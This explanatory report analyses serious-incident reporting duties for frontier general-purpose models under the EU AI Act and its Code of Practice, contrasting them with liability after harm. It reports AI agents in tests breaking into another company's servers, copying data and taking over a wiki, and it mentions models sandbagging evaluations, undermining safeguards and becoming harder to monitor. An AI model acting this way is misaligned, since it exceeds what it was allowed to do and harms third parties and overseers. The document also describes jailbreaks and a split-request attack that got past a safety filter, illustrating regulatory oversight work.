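# Serious incident reporting for general-purpose AI, and how it differs from liability after harm

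## What the EU AI Act requires before harm and what liability does after it

Serious incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when a technology has caused grave harm. Aviation and medicine have had such duties for decades. Since August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has placed one on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The reporting duty works alongside liability, a much older branch of law that lets people who have suffered harm ask a court to make the responsible party pay for it or stop.

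Suppose a developer sets several AI agents to work on a test. Agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out a task by itself, using software tools. The agents find a weakness in another company's servers, break in and copy data, forcing that company to take its service offline for two days. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the journalist Soares (2026) described a real event of this kind from July 2026, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers.

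The developer in the example must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if the break-in led directly or indirectly to one of the grave harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The report has to cover the incident and possible corrective measures. The AI Office does not have to show that the developer was careless, and the victim plays no part in the filing. The victim can separately sue for the cost of two days offline, and perhaps for an order that the conduct stop, but it would have to persuade a judge that the developer is legally responsible for what the agents did.

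Lawyers call the duty to report serious incidents ex ante because it applies whether or not harm has occurred. A developer owes this duty for as long as it has a covered model, and it needs a way to notice and record incidents before any happen. Although a report follows an incident, failing to make one breaks the law even if no victim ever comes forward. Liability is ex post, meaning that a court imposes it after harm. Without harm, or at least a threat of it, there is normally no case to bring.

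| | Ex-ante duty (AI Act, Article 55) | Ex-post liability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Having a covered model; for a report, a serious incident | Harm to someone, or a threat of it |
| Who acts | The provider, then the AI Office | The injured party, then a court |
| Who receives the information | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, in confidence | The other side and the judge, often also the public |
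| What needs proof | That the provider failed to do what the Act requires | Usually damage, a fault or a defective product, and a causal link |
| Remedy | Risk-reducing measures, withdrawal of the model, fines | Compensation, or an order to stop |
| When it comes | Throughout the model's life; reports "without undue delay" | After the harm, sometimes years after |

Neither the AI Act nor liability law replaces the other. A fine under the Act punishes the provider but does not compensate the victim, because the Act contains no right to damages. A court that awards compensation for one break-in does not normally go on to supervise how the developer tests its next model.

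### Which models and companies the Act covers

Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for training a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Providers of all general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties.

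Only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

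A model usually enters this class because its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. Above that threshold, the law presumes that the model matches the most advanced models in capability. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. According to the Commission, if that argument fails, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

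The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, under Article 2 as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Placing a model on the market includes offering it through a programming interface, as a download, or inside an application. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Publishing a general-purpose model under an open-source licence exempts its provider from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

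It is less clear whether the Act covers in-house use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used purely for internal processes, which does not apply to models with systemic risk. But that passage concerns a model that the provider has also built into its own product. It does not clearly settle whether the Act covers a model that the developer is still testing and has not offered to anyone, and an incident like the one in the example could well begin during such testing.

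Few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page refers to a "small number of providers". Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the total at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The number of companies should grow more slowly, because one company can have several of these models. The threshold dates from 2023, however, and training on that scale gets cheaper every year. The Commission has to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but in April it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. If the threshold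 stays at 10^25 FLOP, the duties will spread to companies well behind the frontier.

### The four duties and the AI Office

Article 55(1), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces under the title *Article 55*, puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
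- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The reporting duty depends on an event, while the other three duties apply continuously. An incident can still raise doubts about whether the provider met those three. If a model's own agents carry out a break-in, for example, it is fair to ask whether the provider's evaluations should have revealed the ability and whether its safeguards were adequate to the risk.

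Under *Article 88*, the Commission alone supervises and enforces these duties, through the AI Office. A national authority that wants action against a model provider must ask the Commission to use its powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), those powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model for evaluation, requiring corrective measures, and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

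In July 2026, the Commission clarified how far this reaches by adopting detailed rules of procedure. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access to a model can extend to its source code and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds, on a first look, that the provider has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

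The AI Office plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in effect regular expert talks with each provider, and to keep its formal powers in reserve, according to the Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Limited staff may be part of the reason. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had called for early use of the powers, argued that such a small team should focus on the few providers with the most capable models and should not wait for a major incident.

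### The legal status of the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no deadline more exact than "without undue delay" and does not list what a report must contain. Those details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from 2025 whose Safety and Security chapter covers the four duties. According to Soares, as of July 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code, X had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed at all.

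Meta owes the same four duties as the others but has to show compliance in a different way. A signatory can point to the Code. Under *Article 55(2)*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

Signing the Code gives a provider less protection than meeting a harmonised standard would. A provider that meets a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, so authorities must start by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The Code carries no such presumption. The EU legislature made this explicit in July 2026 in the Act's amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, whose preamble describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code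 by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

For incident reporting, this probably means that the Code's deadlines are good evidence of what "without undue delay" requires, but are not law themselves. If a signatory files late, the Commission would still have to find a breach of Article 55 before it could fine the company. A provider that meets every deadline in the Code has a strong argument that it complied, but the Commission could still find a breach.

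### Article 55 and Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act places a separate duty to report serious incidents on a different group, the providers of high-risk AI systems. They report to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each member state. An AI system is a product built around a model, which is the trained component. A program that ranks job applicants is one example. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

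One event can fall under both articles. If a small firm builds its applicant-ranking tool on a large developer's model and the tool causes serious harm, the firm may have to report the incident to a national authority under Article 73, and the developer may have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55. A system is high-risk because of how it is used, so a general-purpose agent does not qualify merely by being powerful. Unless the agents in the opening example formed part of a high-risk system, only Article 55 would apply to their break-in.

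In September 2025 the Commission published a draft guide and a reporting template for Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A model provider can learn from them how the Commission thinks about incidents, but they do not set the requirements for its own report.

The amending regulation brought the two channels closer together. When the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the high-risk system, the system report now goes to the AI Office as well, and the office forwards it to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and most regulated products.

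### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the penalties. The original *Article 113* applied the whole chapter on these models from 2 August 2025 but delayed the article on fines. During that first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Full enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

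| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including incident reporting |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
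| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The amendment did not change Article 55 or its dates. Lawmakers used it to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026, because technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up their authorities.

Article 73 is outside the sections that the amending regulation delays, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the delayed sections, and until that rule applies, Article 73 seems to bind no one. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties that lawmakers were postponing. On that reading, companies that make high-risk systems don't have to report under Article 73 until at least December 2027. Developers of the largest models,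 however, already face fines if they fail to report under Article 55.

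## Safety measures a provider must have in place before an incident

The other three duties in Article 55, on evaluation, risk reduction and security, apply before an incident occurs. The Act covers them in a few lines, and the Code's Safety and Security chapter, available on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gives the details. The chapter's first eight commitments set out what a signatory must do from a model's development until its retirement.

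Incident reporting depends on this earlier work. A provider that has never tested whether its model can break into servers may not suspect the model when a break-in happens, and a provider without logs cannot reconstruct what its agents did. The Code's drafters warned that information about the run-up to an incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be gone by the time the provider learns of the incident.

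### From the safety framework to the model report

The company records most of the process in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework is its standing policy on systemic risk. In the Model Report, the company applies that policy to a particular model and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The Code has no marking scheme for reviewers, but its wording supports the checks in the right-hand column.

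| Step | What the provider produces | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a framework | A policy with risk thresholds, the safeguards for each, and set points for testing | The AI Office got an unredacted copy within five business days of approval |
| 2. Identify risks | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios for each | The list includes the four risks that the Code makes compulsory |
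| 3. Analyse them | Test results and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is | Others could reproduce the tests, and the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would |
| 4. Decide whether they are acceptable | A reasoned decision with a safety margin | The thresholds are measurable, and the model has yet to reach at least one of them |
| 5. Apply safety mitigations | A description of each safeguard and its limits | The safeguards hold up when testers try to defeat them |
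| 6. Apply security mitigations | A goal that names the attackers to keep out, and measures to match | The measures meet the goal, and the provider justifies any departure from the Code's list |
| 7. Submit a model report | The case for release, with the evidence behind it | The AI Office has the report by the release date |
| 8. Allocate responsibility | Named people and bodies with staff, money and computing power | Someone who does not run research or products monitors the risk |

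The provider must approve its framework at least two weeks before release and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. The framework must include an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

The four compulsory risks in the second step, which include cyber offence and loss of control, are the Commission's examples of systemic risk. The provider must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, such as major accidents or damage to critical infrastructure.

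Most of the duty to evaluate the model falls under the third step. Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires evaluation methods to reflect the state of the art. The Code adds that evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because an attacker may find a way to remove the safeguards, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms during testing. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

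The provider usually makes the decision in the fourth step using tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that it defines for each risk. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not continue developing, releasing or using the model as planned. It must add safeguards, restrict the model or, if necessary, withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment.

Security mitigations, covered by Article 55(1)(d), protect the model itself from theft and leaks. The Code's security goal must cover threats from insiders and from outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Typical measures are encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them. The Code also lists sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out of them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one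 anybody can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

The model report must include all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reviewer can see from these samples whether the model failed a task or refused it. The provider must also state the conditions under which its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit an interim version with the core reasoning on time.

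Executives who run research or products can also be responsible for managing a risk and for responding to a serious incident. The Code presumes that the allocation of responsibility is adequate if, among other things, a different executive monitors the risk and a committee of the board or an independent body oversees it. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of these rules with a detailed checklist. It identifies the division of responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification.

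### Safety mitigations and the standard they must meet

A safety mitigation is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model. Some of the examples in the Code change the model itself, such as cleaning its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. Others control how the model is used, such as filtering inputs and outputs, or giving access to vetted users first and widening it as monitoring results come in. The Code also lists tools that let other companies reduce risks, techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour, and measures for AI agents such as identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring. The last category is emerging methods, including defences against a model undermining its own safeguards.

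None of these is compulsory, but the Code does require the mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model does what it was trained to refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, which remove the refusals by training the model further. The provider has to test whether each important safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to weaken in future. The more the case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be.

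Whether a safeguard is adequate also depends on how the company releases its model. An input filter may be enough for a model that runs only on the company's own servers. If the company publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filter, so it would offer little protection.

### Monitoring after release

A provider cannot report an incident that it never detects. Measure 3.5 of the Code therefore requires monitoring for as long as the model is on the market, and names these methods as examples:

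- feedback from end users;
- reporting channels, including anonymous ones;
- forms for reporting incidents;
- bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws;
- community-run evaluations and public leaderboards;
- frequent conversations with the people a model affects;
- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use;
- scientific work with academics, civil society, regulators and independent researchers;
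- privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs;
- collecting information on breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow;
- monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

For serious incidents in particular, Commitment 9 adds police and media reports, research papers and incident databases.

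A signatory must consider the methods in Measure 3.5 but can choose which to use. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, pointed out that watching public forums was the method that could have revealed OpenAI's agents taking over a dormant German wiki. If nobody was watching those forums, that is a fair criticism of OpenAI's monitoring, but that alone would not breach the Code.

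Two parts of the measure are stricter than the rest. A provider that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model inside those products. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment. This access must cover the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

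The methods work better for some models than for others. A company that offers its weights for download cannot log what people do on their own machines, so it has to rely more on forums, user reports and outside research. Reading chains of thought may also become less reliable. By late November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

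This monitoring also leaves a gap before release, because the Code defines it as starting only when the model goes on the market. Until then, the main check is a series of lighter evaluations at points the provider sets in its framework, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when the model gets access to new tools. An agent may cause trouble in an internal test between two of those points. The commitment to track serious incidents covers the model's whole life, but the Code is much less specific about how to notice one before release.

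### Near misses

The Code, unlike the AI Act, mentions near misses. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and uses the idea in three of the measures that apply before an incident.

Under Measure 2.1, a provider takes near misses into account when it lists risks. Measure 7.6 includes near misses as an example of grounds for believing that the case for a model's release no longer holds. A provider with such grounds must repeat the full risk assessment and update the model report. The bar for reassessing the whole framework is higher under Measure 1.3, because the near miss must be likely to indicate that the risks from at least one of the provider's models are unacceptable.

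Measures 1.3 and 7.6 extend to near misses with similar models, including those of other companies. If one developer's agents nearly cause a disaster, a rival with a comparable model may have to reopen its own assessment. The rival can only do so if it hears about the near miss, and the Code doesn't require anyone to publish one. The AI Office may still learn of some, because every updated model report must come with a log explaining what changed and why.

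Suppose a provider has divided cyber risk into three tiers, and its new model reaches the second because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems with little human help. The provider judges the risk of release unacceptable without safeguards but acceptable with two. It gives the full version only to vetted security firms, and for everyone else a filter blocks requests for attack code. In its model report, the provider compares the risk with and without the safeguards and states that the case for release fails if anyone finds a reliable way past the filter.

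Three months later, the provider's monitoring flags an account. The user split an attack on a water utility's control system into dozens of harmless-looking requests and obtained working code. The attack failed only because the utility had taken that system offline for maintenance.

The provider would presumably block the account at once. Because one of the conditions in the model report has been met, the Code also requires the provider to repeat the full risk assessment, including testing the filter against split requests. If the filter fails, the risk is no longer acceptable by the provider's own criteria, and the provider must restrict or withdraw the model until a better safeguard passes. It could, for example, limit all advanced cyber work to the vetted firms. A new filter can probably go live before the updated report is finished, because the Code requires the report first only when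 the change itself triggered the update, and here the near miss triggered it.

The provider should also reassess its framework, since its policy treated this kind of filter as sufficient for any model in the second tier. The reassessment must cover whether the policy was adequate and whether the provider followed it, for example by retesting the filter as often as it had promised. Once the provider approves the updated framework and model report, it has five business days to give them to the AI Office.

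The weak point is timing, because the Code says only that a provider should update the report within a reasonable time. A separate rule requires a new report every six months for a provider's most capable models, but the provider can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. In this example none of them changed, and only the filter was weaker than the provider had thought.

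### How far providers certify themselves

The provider in the example wrote the tiers, chose the safeguards and judged for itself whether the near miss undermined its case for release. The main criticism of the Code is that it leaves these decisions to the provider. The Code sets no common risk threshold above which a cyber-capable model becomes unacceptable, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its own framework.

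The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains no key performance indicators, states that none should be expected in the final text, and tightens the reporting commitments instead. The Code's term "best practice" refers to what providers of these models accept as best. The Code often requires the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice, but the starting point is still what the industry accepts. According to the European Commission, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, which makes the quality of each company's framework more important.

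The safety frameworks that companies had written by 2025 appear to have left a good deal unspecified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A low score does not prove a breach of the Code, and the researchers acknowledged that those industries have had decades to develop their methods. There is also some reason to doubt that companies will do everything they promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on securing model weights.

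Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces against definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her complaint goes a little too far for signatories, which must explain in the model report how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. But those explanations follow no common format that would make them easy to compare, and the public sees at most a summary.

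The Code's main safeguard against self-certification is outside testing. Independent evaluators must test the model before release alongside the provider's own staff, and they may not depend on the provider financially or take direction from it. A provider is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The first exemption mostly helps smaller or weaker models, because the new model's benchmark scores must not be materially higher than those of the assessed model. The provider selects the evaluators but must justify its choice. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations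 in July 2026.

Outside testing can establish what a model is able to do, but not whether the provider set its tiers correctly, so the AI Office has to review that. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on these models, so it no longer has to rely entirely on what providers choose to tell it.

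Several civil society groups think this is still not enough. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as how much computation a company used and what its evaluations found. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

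The AI Office may be moving in that direction. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announced a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which independent experts get employee-like access to a provider's systems and staff over an extended period. Possible topics include access to models the provider uses only internally, logs of that use, and incident records. With such access, an evaluator could compare a model report with what happened inside the provider, including in the months before release.

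## Deciding whether an event is a serious incident

A provider may learn through monitoring that something has gone wrong, but it only has to report serious incidents. Point 49 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
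- (b) disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

The 2026 amendment left this definition unchanged. To apply it to a model, a provider has to answer four questions:

1. What happened, and was it an incident or a malfunction?
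2. Did one of the listed harms result?
3. Did the model cause that harm, directly or indirectly?
4. Does the Act cover the model?

All four are open to dispute. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open.

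The most detailed interpretation so far is the Commission's September 2025 draft for high-risk systems, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The Commission expressly excluded reports under Article 55 from it, but both articles rely on the same definition, and it would be odd for "serious harm" to mean one thing for an applicant-ranking tool and another for the model inside it. The draft is a weak authority, however, because some of its lists end in empty placeholders and it may never become final in this form. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gave 2 August 2026 as the expected start date for a final version. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version, which the delay to the high-risk rules has made less urgent.

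### What happened

The Act does not define "incident". In the draft guidance, the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as described in the technical documentation. It does not strictly distinguish the two. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, so this first question excludes very few events.

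Whether a model malfunctioned is harder to decide when it did exactly what its user asked. If a criminal gets working attack code from a model that its provider trained to refuse such requests, the provider's safeguard has failed, even though the criminal got the intended result. The Commission's description of a malfunction includes performance under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the EU AI Act defines as use against the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of models with systemic risk have to work out risk scenarios before release, so a provider would struggle to call an attack unforeseeable if it had described a similar one in its own model report.

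Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, while Article 55 binds providers of models. On a literal reading, a model's failure by itself would never count as a serious incident. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in the draft guidance and refers model providers to the Code's Commitment 9 and to its own guidelines on the scope of their obligations.

The mismatch should rarely matter in practice, because a model can't affect anything without other software. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a model gets the tools and permissions to influence the real world when a developer builds it into a system, such as an agent. The wording could matter when an event concerns only the model's files, such as a theft of the weights. It can also cause trouble when a company other than the model's developer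 built the system, since the fault may lie in that company's software.

### Whether a listed harm resulted

Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if the harm has occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose framework the Commission wants to stay close to, similarly uses "AI incident" for events that caused actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that could have caused it. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, is broader because it also requires essential services to report incidents that are capable of causing severe disruption. A hospital might therefore have to report a failed attack on its network, while the provider of the model used in the attack would not have to report it under the AI Act.

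The Act does not define "serious" either. In general, the Commission would consider the scale and scope of the harm and its monetary value. An early commentary, *AI Act Incident Notification*, raised the problem of how to assess the threshold uniformly. That problem is worse under Article 73 because authorities in every member state will apply the definition. Only the AI Office enforces Article 55, so most of the inconsistency there is likely to come from providers, each of which decides what to report.

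The Commission took its criteria for harm to health from guidance on medical devices. Serious harm includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, and any condition that puts a person in hospital or prolongs their stay. Psychological illness counts if it prevents significant activities such as day-to-day functioning, which is relevant to chatbots that people confide in. Medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment also counts, even if it succeeds.

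The test is strictest for critical infrastructure, which means any asset, facility, equipment, network or system that is necessary for an essential service. A disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission would consider it serious if, for example, it might lead to an imminent threat to life. Irreversible damage would be the kind that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, destroys essential records such as patient data beyond reliable recovery, or disables a power substation that takes years to replace. A week-long national blackout might not qualify under this test if every power station restarted afterwards, although it would very probably qualify because of the harm to people's health. If a provider cannot yet tell whether a disruption is permanent when its report is due, the Commission still expects an initial report.

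Under the Commission's draft guidance, an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights significantly and on a large scale. The point on fundamental rights does not contain the word "serious", so read literally it could cover a single unlawful decision. The Commission rejects that reading because the duty to report concerns only serious incidents, and because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

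The same argument works for Article 55, which also refers to serious incidents. But "large scale" does not appear in the definition, and a court could conclude that lawmakers left out "serious" on purpose. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is very similar to the EU's, except that it requires a *serious* violation of rights. A provider also has to judge whether anyone, including its customers, broke the law, often before a court or regulator has ruled.

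According to the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The loss should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, but the amount alone is not decisive. Other factors are the property's cultural or historical importance, the effect on people's livelihoods, and whether the damage is permanent or leads to further damage. These criteria suit a building or a machine better than data, and the draft does not settle whether a copied database or two days of lost business is harm to property. For environmental harm, the Commission relies on existing directives, under which the relevant factors are the prior condition of the place and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

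Model providers have a wider reporting duty than the makers of high-risk systems in one respect. Article 73 limits the makers' duty to infringements of fundamental rights if another EU law already requires equivalent reports or the system is a medical device. Article 55, which covers model providers, has no such exception, so they have to consider all four kinds of harm even if a hospital or grid operator has already notified its own regulator.

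### Whether the model caused the harm

The Commission proposes a but-for test, under which an incident caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it. A likely link is enough. Model providers also do not need proof before they report. The deadlines listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* apply whether a provider has established that its model caused a death or disrupted critical infrastructure, or only reasonably suspects it.

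In all the Commission's examples of indirect causation, the AI system counts as a cause of the harm even though a person or an organisation made the decision that led to it. A doctor relies on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a scan and chooses the wrong treatment. A lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. An employer considers only the CVs that a biased screening tool let through.

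A but-for test sets no limit on how remote a cause can be. Suppose a programmer accepts a faulty function from a coding model, and a supplier that the model provider has probably never heard of builds it into a pump controller. Three years later, the pump fails and floods a factory. The flood would not have happened without the model's error, but it also would not have happened if the supplier had tested the controller.

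Under the draft's one limit, causation should count only where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and not where the incident resulted from unexpected use or unexpected mistakes by users. This excludes many incidents for a tool with a single purpose, such as reading X-rays, but far fewer for a general-purpose model, because its provider sells it for almost any task.

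A narrower reading would fit the purpose of reporting better. The AI Office needs to hear about events that reveal something about a model's risks, and the flooded factory reveals more about the supplier's testing than about the model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives some support for this reading, since its signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But that principle covers only the Code, and the Act's words "directly or indirectly" have no such limit.

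### Whether the Act covers the model

Article 55 clearly covers a model that is on the EU market and poses systemic risk, but it is harder to decide whether it covers a model that its developer has not released. By September 2026 this had become a practical problem. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models got into real-world systems, and that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

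Three provisions suggest that unreleased models are outside the Act:

- Article 2(8), which is still in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose model until they are on the market.

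The rule on who must comply supports the same conclusion. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.

As an exception to the first of these exclusions, the Act applies to testing in real-world conditions. It defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. This exception fits poorly when an agent breaks out of a simulation, because the agent reaches the real world but its developer had not planned a trial there.

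The exclusion for scientific research does not fully cover "product-oriented" research, which the preamble to the EU AI Act treats separately and exempts only until the model goes on the market or into service. The Act does not explain the difference, so Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation based on the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it would be scientific. Using a model to improve the training of the next commercial one would be product-oriented. Pistillo concedes that the line is unclear, since some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, takes place on an enormous scale. A security test of a future product would probably count as product-oriented.

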